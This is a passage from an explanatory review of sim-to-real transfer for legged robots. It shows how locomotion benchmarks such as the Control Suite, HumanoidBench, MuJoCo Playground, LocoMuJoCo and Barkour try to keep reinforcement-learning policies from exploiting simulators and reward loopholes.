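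Researchers usually penalize joint acceleration to discourage jitter, and hard foot impacts to discourage stomping. Without such penalties, policies can develop unwanted movements, such as the foot-tapping that Fu and colleagues saw when they trained without an energy penalty.

Penalties can also prevent learning, because a robot that stands still avoids most of them. Hwangbo and colleagues therefore multiplied their penalties by a factor *k* that started at 0.3 and changed after every training update:

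new *k* = (old *k*)^0.997

After 1,000 updates, *k* is about 0.94. The robot learns to move while the penalties are weak, then refines its gait as the penalties approach full strength.

### Domain randomization

In domain randomization, the simulator draws new physical properties at the start of each episode. Tan and colleagues varied the robot's mass between 80% and 120% of its measured value, the friction of the feet between 0.5 and 1.25, and the delay between 0 and 40 milliseconds. A policy gets a high average return only if its movements work across these ranges. If the real robot behaves like some setting within them, the policy should work on it too.

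On Minitaur, randomization narrowed the gap between simulated and real returns. Across a range of simulated conditions, however, policies trained with randomization had lower average returns than policies trained without it, and their returns varied less. This is clearer evidence of a trade-off between robustness and return than the mixed results from stress tests.

Tan and colleagues also found that policies that sensed the motor angles as well as the body's tilt and rotation scored higher in simulation than policies that sensed only tilt and rotation, but did worse on the robot. When policies used the smaller set of inputs and were trained with randomization, the top three trotted more than three metres in all nine trials.

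Randomization is a poor substitute for correcting a known simulation error. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms*, studied a four-legged robot whose lower legs are driven through linked rods. Simulators often simplify such a leg to a plain chain of joints, which leaves out some of the leg's inertia, or resistance to acceleration. They measured the missing inertia and added it to the simulation, then compared simulated and real speeds as the robot walked in a circle. The gap in the table is the average difference in forward speed and turning rate, as a percentage of the commanded value.

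| Simulation used for training | Gap |
|---|---|
| Simplified legs, leg mass and inertia varied by 5% | 17.3% |
| Simplified legs, mass varied by 30% and inertia by 50% | 21.5% |
| Motor inertia and damping corrected | 15.7% |
| Motor inertia, damping and linkage inertia corrected | 9.9% |

Five laps per method show how much the robot varied between laps, but not how much separately trained policies would vary. The gap also measures agreement with the simulator, not skill. Even so, wide randomization clearly didn't make up for the wrong leg model here. Randomization also isn't always necessary. Ha and colleagues list several successful transfers without it, including walking on the two-legged robot Cassie.

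### Tuning a simulator to match Spot

In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how much a better simulator can improve the performance of a real robot, Boston Dynamics' commercial four-legged Spot. They trained a policy with default settings and ran it on the robot through four sequences of commands, five times each. Then they searched for simulator settings that reproduced the data recorded in those runs.

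The researchers compared the overall distributions of joint angles, joint speeds and policy outputs in the simulated and real robots. Comparing the robots moment by moment would have worked less well, because small errors accumulate until the two are out of step. One of their two measures, the Wasserstein distance, is the least shifting needed to turn one distribution into the other. To reduce the mismatch, they used CMA-ES, the evolutionary algorithm that Raffin and colleagues used for their oscillators, to adjust eight parameters, two for joint friction and six for the motors' torque and speed limits.

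A policy retrained with the new settings ran at a sustained 5.2 m/s on an outdoor track. The baseline policy, trained without this modeling, reached 3.7 m/s, and Spot's default controller has a top speed of 1.6 m/s. This is an example of the optimality gap, because the simulator's errors led to a policy 1.5 m/s slower than one the robot could run.

Miller and colleagues say that modeling sensor noise, friction and torque limits was necessary to reach this speed. But the baseline included none of these, and they also adjusted the reward weights slightly before retraining, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

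### Restricting the policy to what the simulator models well

Engineers can also leave the simulator crude and restrict the policy. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, did this with a soft robotic fish that has a single motor. Swimming is not legged locomotion, but the study describes unusually clearly how a policy can exploit a simulator. Their fluid model ignores the wake and calculates forces only from the body's current velocity, so approximately:

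thrust ∝ (stroke size × stroke frequency)²

In the model, a 30-degree stroke once per second produces the same thrust as a 5-degree flutter six times per second. Real fish get much of their thrust from swirling water, which the model leaves out. When the policy controlled the motor angle directly, it learned to flutter at frequencies where the researchers had never checked the model against data.

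They therefore let the policy choose only the shape and frequency of a smooth wave, which drove the motor. They capped the frequency at 4 strokes per second (4 Hz), the top of the range where they had fitted the fluid model. In simulation, 97% of the power in the tail's velocity was then below 4 Hz, compared with 44% for the unrestricted policy.

In an outdoor pool, the fish came within 5 cm of 11 of 22 fixed targets and within 20 cm of 13. It missed all four targets in one region to the side and rear, apparently because it could not turn tightly enough. It got this close to the others even though the simulated motor had been far stronger and faster than the real one. This seems to conflict with the results from Minitaur and ANYmal, but delays of a few milliseconds probably mattered less for the fish because it beat its tail only about 1.3 times per second.

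Maloney and colleagues acknowledge that they never ran the unrestricted policy on the real fish, so their study shows that a restricted policy can transfer from a crude simulator, but not that the restriction was necessary. A similar restriction may explain why Raffin and colleagues' oscillators transferred well. Gym's tasks don't restrict a policy to motions that the engine models accurately.

### Can a simulator be too realistic?

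Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, argue that work on realistic simulation can hold a project back. Measurements that make one simulator match a robot may not carry over to another, because each simulator handles the physics differently. Once a team has spent months on one simulator, switching takes too much work, so the team can pursue only the research that simulator supports.

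They also argue that realism can make learning harder, especially for large robots. Policies explore by adding random changes to the target angles of the joints. A heavy robot needs stiff joint control to hold itself up, so a small change in target angle requires a large torque. If a robot becomes *c* times as large in every direction, the stiffness it needs grows as *c*⁴, but the torque its motors can produce grows only as *c*³. At twice the size, the same random change uses twice the share of the available torque. The motors soon reach their limits, and the policy learns little from its exploration.

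One proposed method uses two simulators, one idealized and one realistic. A policy first learns in the idealized one, which has weaker joint control and no delay, joint friction or torque limits. A second network learns to predict the body's next position as that policy moves. A new policy then trains in the realistic simulator, with a reward for imitating the predicted positions. Researchers used this method to train a walking policy for Apollo, a full-size humanoid, and ran the policy on the robot.

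This is a plausible solution to a real engineering problem, but there is little evidence for it. The paper gives no hardware measurements and no comparison with a policy trained entirely in the realistic simulator. The proposal also depends on realism at the later stage. Morgenstein and colleagues treat a policy from an idealized simulator as a source of movements to imitate, not as a controller ready for a robot. A high-scoring Gym policy might be useful in the same way if its movements are physically possible.

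### What the robots imply about a Gym score

The working robots show that policies trained in simulation can learn more than simulator tricks. Their success does not show that a high raw Gym score means competent control, and Tan and colleagues' experiment comes closest to showing why. They chose controllers by return in both a plain and an improved simulator, with a reward much like Gym's. The controllers from the plain simulator failed on the robot, while those from the improved one worked. A high return was therefore good evidence of competence only when the simulated motors and delays were realistic.

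Even in a carefully built simulator, policies with similar returns can perform very differently on the robot. Hwangbo and colleagues found that changing the mathematical function inside the network's units could cause such a difference.

Published successes are also a selected sample. A team can revise its rewards and simulator after each failure on the robot, as Booster Lab's procedure explicitly allows, and then report the policy that worked. Failed attempts are seldom published, so nobody knows what share of attempts succeed. But some successes needed little revision on hardware. ANYmal's recovery policy worked on its first attempt, and Hwangbo and colleagues obtained their published results on the second day of robot experiments.

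The robots are better evidence that benchmarks help develop useful learning algorithms. Hwangbo and colleagues trained ANYmal with TRPO, using the default settings from earlier papers on simulated tasks. The Minitaur, Spot and Booster projects used PPO, and the fish project used SAC. These algorithms work outside the benchmarks, although the projects did not test whether lower-ranked algorithms would have worked as well.

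## Benchmarks built to be harder to exploit

The teams behind these robots changed the reward, the body model and the training conditions. Benchmark designers have built many of the same changes into new tasks, so that a high score should require better movement. DeepMind's Control Suite (2018) was an early example. *Barkour* (Caluwaerts, Iscen and colleagues, 2023) is an obstacle course for real four-legged robots. *LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) bases its tasks on recorded movement, and Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger version. *HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) has 27 tasks for a simulated commercial humanoid. *MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025) collects fast simulations of robots that researchers can buy or build.

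| Suite | Locomotion task | Score | Weakness it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control Suite | stand, walk, run or hop | 0 to 1,000 | unlimited reward for speed |
| Barkour | finish an obstacle course | 1 minus penalties | engine artifacts, one-skill tasks |
| LocoMuJoCo | imitate a recording | reward, plus distance from the recording | no description of the movement |
| HumanoidBench | 12 tasks, from walking to mazes | at most 1,000 on ten of the 12 | unrealistic body, easy tasks |
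| MuJoCo Playground | follow steering commands | weighted sum of up to 16 terms | fixed conditions, no penalty for rough gaits |

### Capped rewards and target speeds

The Control Suite's cheetah earns this reward at each of 1,000 steps, where *v* is its forward speed in m/s:

reward = *v* ÷ 10, but never below 0 or above 1

The next table compares this rule with an uncapped reward equal to the speed, as in Gym's HalfCheetah without its effort penalty. The last column shows an invented rule that penalizes going too fast as well as too slowly, with reward exp(−(*v* − 10)² ÷ 25). The figures assume a constant speed throughout the episode.

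| Speed | Uncapped | Capped at 10 m/s | Target of 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5,000 | 500 | 368 |
| 7 m/s | 7,000 | 700 | 698 |
| 10 m/s | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 15 m/s | 15,000 | 1,000 | 368 |

Suppose a cheetah with a sound gait runs at 10 m/s, and a trick that shakes its feet against the simulated floor would add 5 m/s. The trick adds 5,000 points under the uncapped rule, adds nothing under the capped rule, and subtracts 632 points under the target rule. The cap also favors steady running. A cheetah that spends half its time at 5 m/s and half at 15 m/s scores 750 under the capped rule, although its average speed is 10 m/s.

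Now suppose the sound gait reaches only 7 m/s and the trick adds 3 m/s. Below the cap, the reward depends only on speed, so the trick earns 300 points, the same as 3 m/s of better running. A policy that reaches the cap with the trick scores as well as one that reaches it without, so the reward gives no incentive to replace the trick.

A cap therefore helps most when a sound gait can easily reach it. The Control Suite's humanoid has a running target of 10 m/s, close to the average speed of a world-record sprint. With a target that high, the task may differ little in practice from running as fast as possible.

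Tassa and colleagues published scores for three algorithms. The best was D4PG, a version of DDPG that collects experience on many machines at once. After a day of training it scored 960 for humanoid walking, 643 for humanoid running, 892 for the running walker and 613 for the hopper. In a more recent comparison by Chang and colleagues, which covers different tasks and training budgets, the best average on the Control Suite was about 860, so many of the tasks are now close to solved.

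MuJoCo Playground uses a target that changes. An operator, or a random number generator during training, commands a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate, and the main reward is

exp(−(difference between commanded and actual velocity)² ÷ σ)

where σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. Moving faster than the command lowers the reward, and a policy that can only run forward fails most commands. An artifact that helps the body match the command would still pay.

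### How the parts of a reward combine

HumanoidBench uses a model of the Unitree H1, a commercial humanoid, with two robotic hands. Its reward for walking multiplies four factors, each of which is at most 1:

reward = head height × uprightness × effort × forward speed

Full reward requires a head height of at least 1.65 metres, a torso within about 26 degrees of vertical, and a speed of at least 1 m/s. The reward multiplies these factors, so a policy can't make up for failing one by doing well on another. A robot that stands still meets the first two requirements but earns little or nothing, because its speed factor is close to zero. On the stairs task, full reward also requires the head to be at least 1.2 metres above each foot. Under this rule, rolling up the steps, as TD-MPC2's humanoid did in an earlier comparison, would have been a poor strategy.

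Other HumanoidBench tasks add their reward terms together, and some of these have the same problem as Gym's survival bonus. In the task of walking between poles, the reward is split equally between standing upright and speed, so a motionless robot can score nearly 500 of 1,000 points. In the tunnel task, a robot can score up to 600 by holding a still crawling pose. The task of reaching for a point with the left hand gives 5 points per step for an upright pelvis, so a robot that stands still for the full 1,000 steps scores 5,000, the same as in Gym's Humanoid. If the point happens to be within a metre of its hand, the robot scores 10,000, about half the maximum, without reaching at all.

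The walking reward also does little or nothing to discourage some gait problems. The effort factor never falls below 0.8, so driving the motors hard reduces the reward by at most a fifth. The formula has no term for abrupt changes in motor commands or for sliding feet, and it gives the same reward for walking at 3 m/s as at 1 m/s.

Sferrazza and colleagues describe two unwanted strategies that their policies learned. On the hurdles task, the robot ran at the expected speed but did not jump. It adopted a cautious pose that let it hit a hurdle without falling, even though contact cuts the reward to a tenth. On a gymnastics task, it learned to hold on to the bar so the episode would not end, but struggled to swing its body up. Both strategies are physically possible, so they are failures of reward design and exploration rather than artifacts of the physics engine.

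Zakka and colleagues include penalties for foot slip, energy use and abrupt commands among Playground's 16 reward terms, and set the total to zero whenever it would be negative. This probably prevents a policy from gaining by falling early to escape further penalties. But once penalties have cancelled the positive terms, more slipping or shaking doesn't lower the reward any further. Seo and colleagues found with PPO and FastTD3 that penalties also have to suit the algorithm.

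### Realistic bodies and simplified collisions

Playground covers eight different legged robots, including the Unitree Go1 and G1 and Boston Dynamics' Spot, as well as robot arms and hands. The legged robots' policies output target joint angles, and training adds sensor noise and varies friction, payload and hard-to-measure properties of the body. Policies train first on flat ground, then on randomly generated rough terrain. These measures address many of the faults that made early policies fail on hardware.

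The HumanoidBench researchers removed the bulky forearms of the robotic hands to give their humanoid more human proportions. They acknowledge that the result is "not currently a realistic model", but they expect future hands to be slimmer.

Even when the robot model is good, designers often simplify collisions to save time. In Playground's steering tasks, only the feet can collide with anything, so one leg can pass through the other. Policies may exploit this, as the InstantTrack policies probably did.

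Simplified collisions do not always lead to exploitation. Sferrazza and colleagues trained a reaching policy on a humanoid without hands whose only collisions were between its feet and the ground, while random forces pushed on its limbs. Without retraining, the policy then worked in ordinary MuJoCo on the full model, which included all collisions and the extra mass of the hands. They credit the random pushes for this.

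The simplification is also less necessary now. Al-Hafez and colleagues measured simulation speed for 8,192 copies of the G1 on one graphics card. In MJX, the version of MuJoCo that Playground originally used, limiting collisions to the feet raised the speed from about 7,600 to 71,600 steps per second. In the newer MuJoCo Warp, it raised the speed from about 378,000 to 395,000, or less than 5%. Designers can therefore keep full self-collision with little loss of speed, although it still takes somewhat more memory.

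LocoMuJoCo has a single interface for ordinary MuJoCo, MJX and MuJoCo Warp, which makes it easy to switch between them. But all three are versions of MuJoCo, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a result isn't an artifact of the physics engine. ProtoMotions, another motion-imitation library, would allow a more independent check because it supports several simulators with different origins, including Isaac Gym and Genesis.

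### Reference motions

A recording of the intended movement gives a policy much more information than a speed target. In 2023, Al-Hafez and colleagues criticized Gym and the Control Suite for offering only "toy tasks with dynamics fine-tuned for RL". Their alternative had 24 tasks, defined by recordings of movements such as walking, running and carrying a load. The rewards were still simple. The reward for the Talos humanoid's walk compared only the speed of its center of mass with the speed in the recording, and the researchers said it was not useful for training realistic gaits by reinforcement learning alone. They also called measuring the quality of the copied movement an open problem.

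The 2026 version addresses that problem with three measures of the distance between a rollout and its recording:

- The Euclidean measure averages the distance at each moment, so it penalizes a correct movement that comes late.
- Dynamic time warping first stretches or compresses time to align the two movements, then adds up the remaining distances. It mostly ignores lateness.
- The Fréchet distance uses the same kind of alignment but reports only the largest distance, so one badly flung arm can raise it.

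The researchers added these because return and episode length measure how long a policy survives, but not how closely it follows the recording. However, their results suggest that return partly reflects tracking. They trained PPO, SAC and TD3 on a simulated Unitree H1, with 13 recordings and five seeds each. Episodes lasted about 900 to 925 steps for all three algorithms, but PPO's return was about 1,530, SAC's 1,260 and TD3's 1,080. The difference must come mostly from reward per step, which depends on how well the robot matches the recording. All three used the same settings file, so tuning each one separately might change the ranking.

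A larger experiment trained PPO on 11 bodies, for 715 runs in total. A few runs ended with errors 50 to 500 times the typical size, so the training curves show medians to keep these runs from dominating. Medians are reasonable for showing a typical run, but someone choosing an algorithm would also want to know how often it fails this badly.

The algorithm SuperMimic got the best scores in the 2026 paper. It learns a model of the robot and improves the policy in rollouts simulated with that model. For each robot, a single policy learned all 40 recordings in a motion-capture collection.

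| Robot | Share of maximum reward | Recordings failed, by seed | Share of frames completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot X2 Ultra | 0.776 | 1, 0, 0 | 99.7% |
| Unitree G1 | 0.674 | 2, 0, 1 | 99.1% |

The robots almost never fell or strayed far enough to end an episode, but they earned only two thirds to three quarters of the possible reward, so surviving an episode did not guarantee accurate tracking. Because the test used the same 40 recordings as training, it doesn't show whether the policies can follow new movements. It also switched off all noise and pushes, and Al-Hafez and colleagues state that it measures tracking quality rather than robustness.

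Requiring a simulated humanoid to match a recorded motion rules out many strange gaits, since hopping on one leg will not match a recording of a walk. But the recording specifies positions and speeds, not the forces that produce them, so a simulated robot could match a dance perfectly with the help of unrealistic friction or limbs that pass through each other.

### A score measured on a real robot

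Barkour, which takes its rules from dog agility competitions, avoids engine artifacts by scoring the real robot. Caluwaerts and colleagues wanted a benchmark that was "not easily exploitable" and required several skills. On a course 5 metres square, the robot steps off a table, weaves between poles, crosses an A-shaped ramp with 30-degree slopes, jumps over a half-metre board and climbs onto a second table. The score is

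1 − 0.01 × (full seconds over 10.64) − 0.1 × (obstacles failed or skipped)

An 11.5 kg robot built for the course used separate policies trained for walking, climbing and jumping, with a hand-written program to switch between them. A single network was also trained to copy all three policies.

| Controller | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Separate policies (71 runs) | 0.77 | 24.6 s |
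| Single network (19 runs) | 0.73 | 25.8 s |
| Two small dogs | 1.00 | 9.0 s |

The best published run took 20.4 seconds, cleared every obstacle and scored 0.91. The jump was the hardest part, with a success rate of 38%.

The scoring rule also has a loophole. A robot that walked straight from the first table to the second within 10.64 seconds would skip three obstacles and still score 0.7, nearly as much as either controller's average. Skipping a single obstacle raises the score only if it saves more than ten seconds. The robot needed about 9.3 seconds for the weave poles, so skipping them would not have helped, but it would help a slower robot. Caluwaerts and colleagues chose a single score because a benchmark with many measures, such as an earlier proposal with 13, lets researchers concentrate on a few favorites. Publishing the list of cleared obstacles with the score would close most of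 the loophole.

Because the obstacles stay in the same places, a policy can also memorize the course. The researchers trained another network on 64 successful runs, giving it the robot's position instead of steering commands, and it averaged 0.57. When it missed a pole, it kept zigzagging in the right shape but in the wrong place. The single network from the table did better in a test outside its training. With the obstacles moved and new steering points, the robot climbed the ramp from the opposite end and jumped in a different place.

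### Evidence that a suite resists exploitation

Designers usually argue that their benchmarks are hard to exploit by describing the features they built in. Stronger evidence would come from deliberately searching for exploits, running the top-scoring policies in an independent physics engine, and comparing how policies rank in simulation and on real robots.

Tassa and colleagues did the first of these when they ran learning algorithms on every task and revised the designs. They point out that people spent more than ten person-years testing Atari games but cannot play continuous control tasks. A3C, one of the three algorithms with published scores, earned about 1 point out of 1,000 for humanoid running, so it is very unlikely to have found an exploit there. Designers would need to repeat the search for exploits with each of the stronger algorithms that have since appeared.

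Low scores don't show that a benchmark resists exploitation either, because a task can be hard to learn and still have exploits that a better algorithm will find. When Sferrazza and colleagues introduced HumanoidBench, they gave four algorithms about two days per run, and all of them fell short of the success threshold on most tasks. Much of the difficulty came from the hands. The full robot takes 61 commands per step. Holding the hands still during the walking task cut this to 19 and restored most of the lost performance, which shows that the search was hard. Scores have since risen, and the best average in Chang and colleagues' 2026 comparison was about 590 on the tasks without hands.

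Playground's policies ran on a physical Go1 and three physical humanoids without retraining. The Go1 recovered from a kick at about 2 m/s, and one of the humanoids followed commands on slippery ground. Zakka and colleagues report an 86% success rate over 35 trials for a robot arm that turns a block, but they describe the walking tests only in words and videos. The walking tests therefore show that the suite can produce working controllers, but not how often those controllers fail.

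The hardware evidence for LocoMuJoCo is one 43-second dance routine, which a policy performed on the AgiBot X2 Ultra using only the robot's own sensors. The team first tested the policy in plain MuJoCo, then on a simulated robot that communicated through the real robot's software, which added realistic delays. The policy had completed 99.9% of its training recordings in simulation, but one routine is too little to tell whether it would do nearly as well on the real robot.

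Barkour reports that its standard domain randomization worked below 1 m/s but left a notable gap between simulation and reality above 2 m/s. The team also had to vary the torso's inertia, the motor model and joint friction. Realistic design seems to help less at higher speeds, where Gym's highest scores also lie.

The papers that introduced these suites do not compare how a set of policies ranks in simulation with how it ranks on a robot. Similar tests on the Open Ant and on Khor and Weng's humanoid are not encouraging, because the training score did not identify the best policy in either test. Playground would suit such a comparison well, because many laboratories already own the robots it simulates.

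### What the harder suites cost

Realistic benchmarks sometimes require a lot of time and equipment. Sferrazza and colleagues spent 36 hours training one reaching policy and 60 hours training another. Barkour took about 3,600 attempts on two robots, with roughly 24 hours of continuous operation and 60 km of travel. It also needs a motion-capture system to locate the robot, and its score reflects the robot's build as well as its controller.

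Training is fast in other suites. In Playground, the first stage takes about five minutes for the Go1 and under half an hour for the humanoids on two graphics cards. Tuning the reward takes more effort. Each reward term needs a weight, and Zakka and colleagues say designers have to adjust the reward repeatedly because trained robots often behave in unexpected ways. Groups that choose different weights can't compare their returns.

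New versions of old tasks also break comparisons with past work. Playground includes most of the Control Suite, but its developers changed some models to run faster, for example by limiting how many times the engine refines its contact forces and how many contact points it considers. A score of 800 in Playground may not mean the same as 800 in the original, and the cruder contact calculations could introduce new artifacts.

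Simple tasks are often better for debugging. Most of Playground's Control Suite tasks train in under ten minutes on one graphics card, and several have only one motor. If a new algorithm cannot balance a pole on a cart, the code probably has a bug, which would be much harder to find with a humanoid that needs 61 commands per step. Robust Gymnasium adds disturbances to familiar bodies, including Gym's, so researchers can test robustness on tasks they already understand.
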